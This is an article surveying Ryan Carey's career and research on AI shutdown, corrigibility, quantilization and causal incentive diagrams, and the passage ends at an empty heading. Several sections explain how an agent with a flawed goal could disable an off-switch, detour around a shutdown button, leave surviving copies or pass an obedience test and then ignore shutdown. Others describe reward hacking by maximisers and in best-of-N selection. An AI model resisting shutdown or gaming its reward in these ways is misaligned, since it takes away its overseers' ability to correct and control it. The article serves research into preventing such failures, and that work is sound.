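# Ryan Carey on AI Shutdown, Agent Incentives and Human Control

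## Carey's career, his public writing and the shutdown problem

Ryan Carey is an AI safety researcher who studies whether an AI system with a flawed goal will still accept correction from the people in charge of it. His technical papers cover shutdown commands in systems that learn human values, quantilization (a way of choosing actions that doesn't simply take the highest-scoring one), and the use of causal diagrams to identify incentives. A 2023 paper he wrote with Tom Everitt of DeepMind formally defines human control. Before most of that work, he helped build the online institutions of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good.

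### From medicine to AI safety

Carey studied medicine at Monash University in Melbourne from 2008 to 2012. In an early thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he introduced himself as a junior doctor interested in steering emerging technologies. He completed a master's degree in bioinformatics at Imperial College London in 2014–15. According to his CV, he spent 2016 and 2017 as an assistant research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, and as an intern at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He interned at OpenAI in 2018. He was also a contractor for the research company Ought, probably around the same time. According to the Foresight Institute's *Ryan Carey* page, his work there was on combining the answers of safe question-answering systems.

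In November 2018 he returned to the Future of Humanity Institute as a research fellow, and he led its AI safety team from 2019 to 2022. He began an Oxford doctorate in statistics under Robin Evans in 2020, and in 2021 he co-founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study the incentives of AI systems. His thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, is dated June 2024, and in its acknowledgements he traces the idea to conversations with Everitt in 2019. According to MATS's *Ryan Carey* page, he has also done quantitative research at the trading firm Optiver and is now a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Neither job is on his CV, whose last entries date from 2023, so both probably came later.

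### The Effective Altruism Forum and the Handbook

The Forum opened on 10 September 2014. In his launch notice, *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*, Carey said it was meant to improve "the quality of effective altruist discussion and coordination". The firm Trike Apps built the site from the code of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, so it had the same searchable archive, nested comments and karma (a score for posts based on readers' votes). It began with no institutional affiliation. Carey expected that few users would want to discuss the technical side of AI, and that those who did would go to LessWrong.

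Readers of the notice mostly worried about who would write for the site and how it would be moderated. One hoped that moderators would shut down divisive arguments about race and gender. Another replied that heavy moderation had already stifled LessWrong, and that good software could sort posts by quality instead. A third wanted full-time charity workers on the Forum and thought it would waste its potential if it drew mainly on LessWrong's readers. Carey replied that he would first win bloggers' goodwill and collect enough material to make the site attractive, then recruit regular contributors. Writers published 43 posts in the first month, adding to roughly 100 that the site had inherited from an older blog.

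In 2015 Carey compiled the *Effective Altruism Handbook* from existing essays, with some help from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to 80,000 Hours' *Announcing the effective altruism handbook* (2015), it had 24 short chapters in five parts. These cover the basic ideas, the evaluation of charities, careers, the choice of causes, and the work of seven organisations, including MIRI. In his own announcement, *Effective Altruism Handbook*, Carey wrote that many people want to do good but do not know where to learn how to do it well. Replies were warm and mostly practical. One reader found the length of 135 pages daunting until he noticed the type size. CEA consulted Carey before replacing the book with a new edition three years later.

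The careers part opens with William MacAskill's essay "Don't Get a Job at a Charity: Work on Wall Street". Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known person to follow that path of taking a high-paying job to give the money away.

### After the collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed in November 2022 after its leaders passed customers' money to his trading firm. Others wanted to investigate what the movement's leading figures had known. Carey thought it unlikely that they had known of the fraud, so he doubted that this was the right inquiry. He called for a broader one into how this could have happened. It would cover what part the movement's ideas had played in FTX's decisions, whether people in the movement could have seen the trouble coming or trusted Bankman-Fried less, how to mitigate the harm, and which conditions to remove to prevent something similar.

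Carey makes his fuller argument in *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* (2023), most of which he drafted in February of that year. He blames bad actors, naivety among the people around them, and a set of attitudes he calls "risky beneficentrism": a high appetite for risk, a focus on the scale of outcomes, a readiness to act alone, and a willingness to break norms for the greater good. He argues that FTX's founders were not following the movement's values correctly, but that insiders saw bold altruism in features that would have alarmed outsiders, such as lax governance and a base in the Bahamas.

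In the essay, Carey thought that some grantmakers and leaders had changed their views too little, and noted that their influence depended on their roles in effective altruism. He called CEA's annual update vacuous because it cited CEA's metrics to report a great year, while the movement as a whole had its worst. He also objected that for almost a year people from FTX's grantmaking fund still made up 40% of the UK board of CEA's parent charity. He recommended better governance, a more professional and less communal culture, and active efforts to keep out manipulative people. He opposed renaming the movement because he thought it would be deceptive. He did not want to wind the movement down, but expected communities built around single causes to overtake it. He conceded that an AI safety community founded by the same people could inherit the same faults, since people can use the threat of extinction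 to justify reckless acts just as easily.

David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities gave the reply with the most data. He disputed the essay's phrase "reputational collapse", saying that surveys of the community showed only a limited fall in morale and that the wider public had barely reacted. Carey answered that his argument depended little on the phrase, and then reread the surveys. Satisfaction had dropped by 0.5 on a ten-point scale, but he considered this a moderate effect (about 0.4 standard deviations) because most people answer close to 7. In the same data, 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and the most disaffected had presumably left without answering. Further data, announced in a later comment under the essay, showed "a clear and sizable deterioration" on several measures. This supports Carey on the direction of the change,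 though "collapse" still looks too strong.

Another commenter said the movement was mainly a victim, like someone who lends a car that is then used in a robbery. Carey agreed that most people in it were victims but saw negligence too. FTX had kept receiving support despite warnings from early staff of the trading firm, and grantmakers had paid out its foundation's money before it was in a separate bank account. His critics called this hindsight and asked what rule an ordinary member should have followed at the time. Most of Carey's examples concern people with inside knowledge, so they don't answer that question.

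The longest exchange was about whether a movement can stop being a movement. A commenter called JWS argued that shared ideas will always pull people back together under a common banner. Carey proposed a patchwork of professional networks that shared a funding community but not a brand. He reasoned that mid-sized companies rarely turn into cults, whereas movements use social pressure to motivate young idealists and so put them in vulnerable positions. He offered no systematic comparison to support this hypothesis.

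### Advice on careers in AI safety

Replying to an essay that urged more people to become research leads in AI safety, Carey agreed that the field needs them and that a doctorate helps, but said few positions exist for them afterwards. In his view, large funders mostly want work in a narrow range of areas, and following a funder's agenda defeats much of the purpose of leading research. Small funders can take more than three months to decide on a one-year grant. University posts pay far less and require teaching and a willingness to move. Until better options existed, he found it hard to feel good about persuading people to take this route. He wanted multi-year grants, an organisation modelled on a university department, and funders who would back promising individuals whatever their agenda. He counted himself among the research leads with unattractive options, and wrote that a big part of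 him wanted to leave the field for a while.

Elsewhere Carey listed incentives that push people who work on the long-term future towards experiments rather than theory, towards making grants rather than living on them, and towards companies that build more capable AI. Each incentive comes from pay or job security. He also criticised effective altruist organisations for offering internships that lead to a job for only a tiny fraction of interns.

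### How long could computing budgets keep growing?

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months, from the image recogniser AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford this growth.

A doubling every 3.5 months is a tenfold rise every 0.97 years. Over the same period the price of a unit of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on which trend one trusts. The cost of the largest experiment grows at the difference between the two rates. In factors of ten per year:

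growth in cost = 1/0.97 − 1/T, where T is 4 or 12 years.

Carey concluded that cost rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He made a small error in his footnote by using 0.97 as the growth per year, when it is the number of years a tenfold rise takes. The formula above gives 1.05 to 1.28 years.

Carey started from an estimated cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. He set one spending ceiling at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google, and another at $200 billion, which is 1% of US GDP and about the share that the Manhattan Project reached. He also considered new hardware that would make computation a thousand times cheaper than the ordinary trend would.

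| Ceiling on one experiment | Years until the trend reaches it, Carey | Years with the slip corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (a technology company) | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| $200 billion (the US government) | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| $200 billion, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

His published range was 3.5 to 10 years, and the correction barely changes it. He presented these figures as upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner if AI research turned out to be less economically useful.

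He then estimated when the trend would reach the computation needed for several biological benchmarks. On a middling estimate, simulating a human brain takes 10^18 operations per second. Simulating one for eighteen years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second), compared with 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. The trend would reach that amount within 3.5 years. It would take another 14 months to reach the amount needed to simulate a brain for about 300 years, the time a person would need to play AlphaGo Zero's practice games. Re-running the evolution of nervous systems remained decades away. Carey guessed that human-level AI could arrive before or after the trend reached the amount needed for the 300-year simulation.

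Others drew different lessons from the same trend. The 2019 post *On AI and Compute* argued that Carey's milestones were nearer than he thought, because physically simulating a brain takes far more computation than the brain usefully performs. Ben Garfinkel, in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, was more pessimistic, arguing that if recent progress had needed such large increases in computation, each further increase should produce less progress than people had supposed.

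The trend ended almost immediately. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. The language model GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, about as much as Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and less than a thousandth of his ceiling for private spending. His upper bound held, but growth stopped for reasons other than the spending limit he had calculated.

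The starting point is part of the explanation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, measured growth of 4 to 5 times a year up to May 2024, while OpenAI's doubling time implies nearly 11 times a year. Epoch treats AlphaGo Zero as an outlier because most of that program's computation went into simulating games. Carey's extrapolation, if continued to the private ceiling, gives a training run of about 10^27 operations by early 2022. Epoch estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, used a twentieth of that.

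Carey's $20 billion limit on what a company could plausibly spend now looks low. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, though that covers the whole company and not a single experiment.

The milestones have aged less well than the budget arithmetic because they hold the quality of algorithms fixed. Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. Epoch had credited scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. The balance may have shifted, or Anthropic and Epoch may be measuring different things. If Anthropic is right, the date when computation reaches the scale of a brain is a poor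 guide to when a machine will match a person.

### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Designers can rarely write down a goal that captures everything they want. The errors they leave in a system's goal, starting beliefs or model of the world are called misspecification, an old problem that becomes more serious as systems become more capable. Carey opens his thesis with the worry that a capable agent with a misspecified goal could have an incentive to ignore a shutdown instruction, or to prevent anyone from giving it.

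An agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown without any wish to survive. Suppose an agent scores 10 points if it finishes its task and none if its overseers shut it down, which has a 30% chance of happening. If it leaves the off-button alone, its expected score is 7. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, its expected score is 9, so a system that maximises its score will disable the button. The calculation is the same whether the points track something people value or a designer's mistake, and people most need the button when the points track a mistake.

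Even a working shutdown button is not enough, Carey notes, because an agent might leave copies of itself that keep acting after the original stops, or influence whether its overseers give the instruction at all. He acknowledges that some experts think such scenarios are unrealistic or a distraction from problems like unfairness, and that agreement is hard to reach because the case for the risk rests on guesses about future systems.

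Nate Soares and three coauthors gave the desired behaviour its standard description in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers and does not manipulate them. They set four conditions:

1. The system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers.
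3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as the off-button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

An agent that merely doesn't object to shutdown could meet the first condition but fail the third, because it would have no reason to repair a broken button. The fourth condition rules out the surviving copies. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *New paper*, Carey interprets Soares and his coauthors as wanting a last resort, a button that still works after the system has seen a programmer's suggestion and refused it. Such a button must work even if the rest of the system has serious errors. Soares and his coauthors examined several ways to build a goal with these properties, but none met all their requirements.

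## Why a flawed goal can defeat a shutdown command

Soares and his coauthors tried to add good shutdown behaviour to a goal that the agent takes as given. Researchers working with Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, instead made the agent uncertain about its goal. In their design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an AI share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. The AI tries to maximise that reward while learning about it from the human's behaviour. Recent papers call this set-up an assistance game.

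### Why an uncertain robot leaves the switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can bypass the off-switch and act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger.

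Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human knows which case holds and stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

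The gain shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human in this example gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch once e exceeds 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions.

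The proof assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are correct, so 0.6 and 0.4 must be the right probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors in those beliefs to later work. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took up part of the question in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), where they proved that a robot with correct beliefs does at least as well by acting on its estimate of the human's preferences as by obeying every order. In their simulations, a robot whose model omitted features the human cared about disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra features in its model erred towards obedience.

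### Carey's games

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) put the error in the reward function itself. In his games, the human's reward depends on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ. The human recommends an action, and the agent infers what it can about θ from the recommendation, then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Action a has a value of 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The alternative, a′, has a value of 1. A correctly programmed agent follows the human's advice because the advice reveals θ. In 10% of cases, however, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent believes that a has a value of 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so nothing the faulty agent could learn about θ would change its choice, and it takes a whatever the human recommends.

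The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. The human loses 50 in each such case, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since no outcome gives the human more than 2, no policy makes the game worth playing. Carey then adds a shutdown button and tries to make it work.

He first makes the button optional: the agent passes through a state where the human can tell it to shut down, for a reward of 0, and it decides whether to comply. The faulty agent compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey, the human can recommend a′ and then order a shutdown if the agent ignores the advice. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the game is worth 0.9. (A human who gave those orders only when θ is 1 would do better still, at 1.45.)

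The hard-coded button stops working once the agent can reach the same payoff by another route. The faulty agent predicts that people will make mistakes and might press the button, so it takes the other route. A reward of 100 for shutting down removes that motive, but it gives a working agent the same incentive to shut down. Both versions then shut themselves down, leaving the human with no benefit from either.

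Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is a subtler form of compensation. It gives the agent, for shutting down, the utility it would have expected from continuing, so that it should neither seek nor avoid the button. Carey tests a simple version that calculates this compensation once the agent has reached the button. The agent then values shutdown and continued operation equally, so even a trivial difference between the routes determines which one it takes. If going around the button lowers its utility by 0.01, the faulty agent walks up to the button and lets the human turn it off. But if going around adds 0.01, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button and the human loses 50 whenever θ is 1.

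| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes a regardless of advice | −1.05 at best |
| Optional button | Ignores the command | −1.05 at best |
| Hard-coded button | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded button with a way around it | Goes around | −1.05 at best |
| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutdown | Shuts down, as a working agent also does | 0 |
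| Utility indifference, going around costs 0.01 | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| Utility indifference, going around earns 0.01 | Goes around | −1.05 at best |

Carey shows only that the losing games are negative; −1.05 is what his payoffs imply if everything else goes as well as possible.

Calculating the payment before the agent chooses its route would make the agent exactly indifferent, leaving its choice undefined. The human could break ties, but the agent would be indifferent whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown. It would defer to the human in all those cases, so there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

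Carey matches the failures to the conditions for corrigibility, stated specifically for shutdown. An agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and the game with the optional button violates this condition. It should have no incentive to prevent the press, but it has one in the games where it takes a detour. It should have no incentive to press the button itself, but a reward of 100 gives it one. Finally, it should create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. The detour games violate this condition too, because Carey treats the detour as equivalent to the agent removing the parts of itself that carry out the command.

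### A shutdown module with few parts

The earlier theorems don't cover these games because those theorems assume the agent has the right beliefs about θ and the right formula for turning θ into reward. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the agent's starting beliefs) would cause the same trouble, and that a wrong discount rate could cause related problems. For uncertainty alone to make an agent safe, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers would use approximations, any of which could contain a bug. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

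He makes the same objection to policy mixing, a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether its model fits those orders. If the model fits well, the robot starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise it keeps obeying. Carey imagines an agent whose model merges a good action and a bad one into a single action, which it always carries out as the bad one. During the trial the human keeps choosing the good action. The agent sees the merged action each time, scores its predictions as perfect, and then takes the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the agent passes the test and never obeys a shutdown command again.

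Carey wants a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands, with code that people can verify. It must be able to override the rest of the system. The system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and should have some small incentive to keep it. All of this must hold even if the reward function, the prior or the list of available actions is badly wrong. He concludes that such systems seem "quite feasible" within CIRL, but he doesn't construct one. Verifying the module's code would settle only the first requirement, since the agent in some of the games goes around a button that works perfectly.

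### How strong is the argument?

Critics can correctly reply that every method fails if someone implements it wrongly. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but he objects that CIRL's guarantee depends on the whole model of human values, which is also the part most likely to need correcting. The reply does weaken his numerical argument. If the probability of a fault is p, his first game has an expected value of at most 1.5 − 25.5p, so it would be worth playing without a shutdown button if p were below about 5.9%. The games show that a faulty agent can ignore correction, but not how often designers would build one.

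CIRL agents can also disobey even when their models are sound. The off-switch game lasts one round, but suppose it lasts 100 and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1. If it proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut down, the robot expects more value from staying on for the remaining 99 rounds and proposing the second. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because an order to shut down then implies that no better action is available.

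Human error becomes a problem again in longer games. People find a plan with many steps hard to judge, and a robot that expects them to reject good plans 10% of the time will sometimes override them. It could ask about one small step at a time, but answering takes effort, and a robot that considers this effort will sometimes act without asking. These failures are milder than the ones in Carey's games, because the robot typically pauses or looks for a better proposal and is unlikely to carry out the one the human just rejected. But this depends on the robot having well-calibrated uncertainty, which the robots in Carey's games lack.

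The most serious dispute concerns what happens when the AI has finished learning. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this "problem of fully updated deference" with an AI that has mislearned human values and wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Although the AI seems to have a reason to defer to people, because they know the colour and it doesn't, it does better by resisting shutdown, finding out the colour and then making the paperclips, so an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist now.

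Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. He added that an AI whose model of human values was 0.1% off would still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that the AI would stop deferring once it expected no further evidence worth collecting, even if it wasn't certain. He thinks any learning rule people can now write down would leave the AI far from human values at that point. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

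Carey's faulty agent is a small example of such a model. Its reward function has no value of θ for which a is worse than a′, so the agent can't learn that the human prefers a′. This is the zero-probability case that Russell described, and a single wrong sign produces it. The error is also far larger than 0.1%.

Later work has mostly moved away from relying on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's result as a limit on the off-switch theorem. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues have shown that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent explicit safety goals and proves that they produce corrigible behaviour in a version of the off-switch game. The proof assumes the goals are specified correctly, so Carey's question about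 programming errors presumably applies to them too. Assistance games have also become more practical. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, but this is progress on helpfulness and doesn't test shutdown.

### Quantilization

A shutdown button limits the harm after an agent has started to pursue a bad goal. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard the agent pursues the goal. Her method, quantilization, starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human might take, each weighted by its likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by its imperfect goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions in that distribution.

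A q-quantilizer chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If actions can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits, its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 equally likely actions. One is a disaster that causes 1,000 units of harm, the rest are harmless, and the flawed goal ranks the disaster first. Imitating the base distribution causes 1 unit of harm on average. A maximiser always picks the disaster and causes 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 actions, so it picks the disaster with probability 1/100 and its expected harm is 10 units. A 0.01-quantilizer's expected harm is 100 units.

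According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and do badly when ordinary actions tend to have extreme effects. They also do badly in repeated games, because the factor of 1/q can apply at every step. With q = 0.1, ten separate choices could make a disastrous sequence ten billion times more likely.

Taylor's bound limits how much can go wrong, but it doesn't show whether quantilizing is the best choice. Carey addresses that question in a post, *when to use quantilization*, and in a workshop paper. He defines a "robust reward problem", in which true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward I, which it can't. The agent also gets demonstrations from a human. Carey assumes the average implicit reward in these demonstrations is no worse than −k, since teachers may leave something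 out of their instructions but should not keep making the mistakes they forgot to mention. He then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed performance.

- If the implicit reward can be very negative but never positive, a q-quantilizer is guaranteed its average explicit reward minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee, provided q is chosen well. A pure optimiser has no guarantee, because its favourite action might hide an unlimited loss. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations can fail in the same way, since it also tends to settle on a single action.
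- If losses have a limit, −c, but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either optimising, which secures the highest explicit reward minus c, or imitating, which secures the demonstrations' average minus k.
- If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Even in the first case, the benefit of quantilization depends on how much the explicit reward rises among the better actions. If k = 1 and demonstrations average 10, imitation guarantees 10 − 1 = 9. If the better half averages 13, a 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 13 − 2 = 11. If the top tenth averages 18, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 18 − 10 = 8. Quantilization is worthwhile when fairly common actions score much better than average.

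Carey thinks that a fully general, autonomous task belongs to the third case, since its side effects could be enormous in either direction. For quantilization to suit a narrower task, he thinks doing modestly better than a human must be enough, and everything important must appear in either the goal or the demonstrations. The AI must also not make rare, hugely beneficial side effects less frequent, and the explicit reward must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. An everyday example from a discussion under the post is a school that hires at random from teachers whose pupils' test scores pass a threshold. This works if faked performance among the candidates is limited, but fails if they all game the test as much as they can. Carey wrote that it was still unclear whether any important real task qualifies, and called for experiments.

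### Carey's experiments and later tests

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ran some himself. He adapted three standard simulated tasks so that the agent's explicit reward differed from what the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car-RR a car must escape from a valley quickly, but the reward is for being far to the right. He had 901 recorded attempts by a human player.
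- In Hopper-RR a one-legged robot must stay up and move forward, but the reward is for leaning forward at the ankle. Carey and a student volunteer recorded more than 3,700 attempts in about four hours.
- In Video Pinball-RR the reward is the game score, but the designer dislikes a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers to collect points. The 380 recordings came from a public dataset.

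For each task, he compared an imitator trained on all the recordings, quantilizers trained on only the best-scoring recordings (from the top half down to the top 1%), and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the explicit reward.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. The maximisers earned high explicit rewards but performed badly: the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers' results against imitation were much weaker. Only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper-RR did substantially better than imitation, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous.

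The results also didn't match the theory. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, because its hidden penalty could never become a bonus, yet quantilization did best in Hopper-RR. Carey points out that his agents saw a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal quantilizer. The experiments used three toy tasks and five training runs per method, so they provide little evidence about larger systems. In an earlier analysis, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) found that picking at random among high-reward states works if states with genuine rewards greatly outnumber those with corrupted ones.

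Researchers still discuss quantilization, but it has had little testing in modern systems. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) suggests it as one possible way to avoid the catastrophes that maximisers cause in its models. Shah, Irpan and colleagues note in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that most methods of this kind remain untested in frontier systems. They call for experiments to measure how much these methods reduce performance and whether they can be made competitive. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a rival remedy, objects that it is hard to say what counts as "good enough".

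Best-of-N sampling, a close relative in practical use, draws N candidate outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. It can pick an output at most N times as often as the model would produce it, so Taylor's reasoning limits the expected hidden harm to N times the model's own. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality can rise as selection becomes stronger and then fall beyond a threshold, and proposes hedging between the score and the original model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that control robots. As N grows, selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high. Its experiments with a softer rule, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring actions, use 75 candidates. With that many, Taylor's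 bound would still allow 75 times the original model's expected harm.

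## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

Carey analysed each of his shutdown games separately by writing down the payoffs and working out what the faulty agent would do. Around 2019 he and Everitt began looking for a more general method that designers could apply before training a system and without knowing exact payoffs. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, explains that such a method is needed because training schemes often create incentives that their designers did not expect, such as an incentive to manipulate users or avoid correction.

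### Decisions, utilities and arrows

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects. Some nodes represent an agent's decisions, some represent the utility it tries to maximise, and the rest represent other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses. Any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict what a trained system will do, and required every arrow to match a real cause.

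One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user. Its decision is which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions.

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) gives each variable in such a diagram, except the decision, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a random input. The agent supplies the function for the decision, called its policy. Anyone with the full model can then change one variable, keep the random inputs the same, and compute what would have happened.

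A comment under *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives a numerical example of a recommender that picks five posts and offers them one after another until the user declines to click. The user clicks on a cat post 50% of the time and on a panda post 40% of the time, but one panda post is enough to make the user click on every later one. Five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts earn 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas. In the counterfactual where the user's opinions stayed as they would be after cat posts, the panda posts would earn 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵, or 0.66 clicks.

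That answer depends on the diagram's functions and probabilities, but the arrows alone can rule out some incentives. A test that uses only the arrows is sound if it never rules out an incentive that some choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram could produce. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that no such choice could produce. No test based only on the arrows can improve on one that is both sound and complete. Carey and his coauthors proved that each of their incentive tests has both properties in diagrams with a single decision.

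### What a grade predictor will use

In another of their examples, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. The model's inputs are the student's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Gender has no effect on grades in this invented cohort.

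The first step is to find the material observations. An observation is material if the agent's best attainable expected utility would fall without it. The graph rules out an observation if it shows that the observation can carry no further information about the utility once the agent knows its other observations and its own decision. Gender is linked to accuracy only through the prediction itself, so it is ruled out. High school is also linked to accuracy through education and the actual grade, so it may be material.

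The next step is to delete the useless arrow from gender to the prediction and trace the remaining paths. One runs from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race, meaning that every optimal policy's decision may depend causally on race. The diagram rules out one on gender.

This bears on counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision meets it if changing a person's sensitive attribute, along with everything that follows from the attribute, would leave the probabilities of each decision the same:

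P(D_a′ = d | observations, a) = P(D = d | observations, a)

Here a is the person's actual attribute, a′ is an alternative, and D_a′ is the decision the person would have received with a′. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies break this standard exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Kusner's graph test checks only whether a path leads from the attribute to the decision, so it flags both gender and race. The model could discriminate by gender, but doing so would not improve its accuracy.

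The proposed remedy is to hide the high school from the model. This removes the incentive, but in the example it leaves gender as the only input, and gender carries no information. The best remaining policy therefore gives every applicant the same prediction.

Some critics think counterfactual fairness is too strict a standard. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that estimates the risk of a car accident from a driver's address, which is influenced by race. Kilbertus and colleagues had objected that counterfactual fairness condemns such a model even if address is a reasonable thing to consider. One response in the paper is to count an incentive as unfair only if the model would also benefit from having the person's race as an input. In this example it would not, because race adds no information about accident risk beyond what the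 address provides.

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst et al., 2022) addresses a related problem. It compares the disparity between groups in a model's predictions with the disparity in its training labels, and calls any increase "introduced unfairness". A model can introduce unfairness even when the labels are fair, by relying on a feature correlated with the sensitive attribute. Whether training rewards this depends partly on how the training process scores errors.

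### What a recommender will try to change

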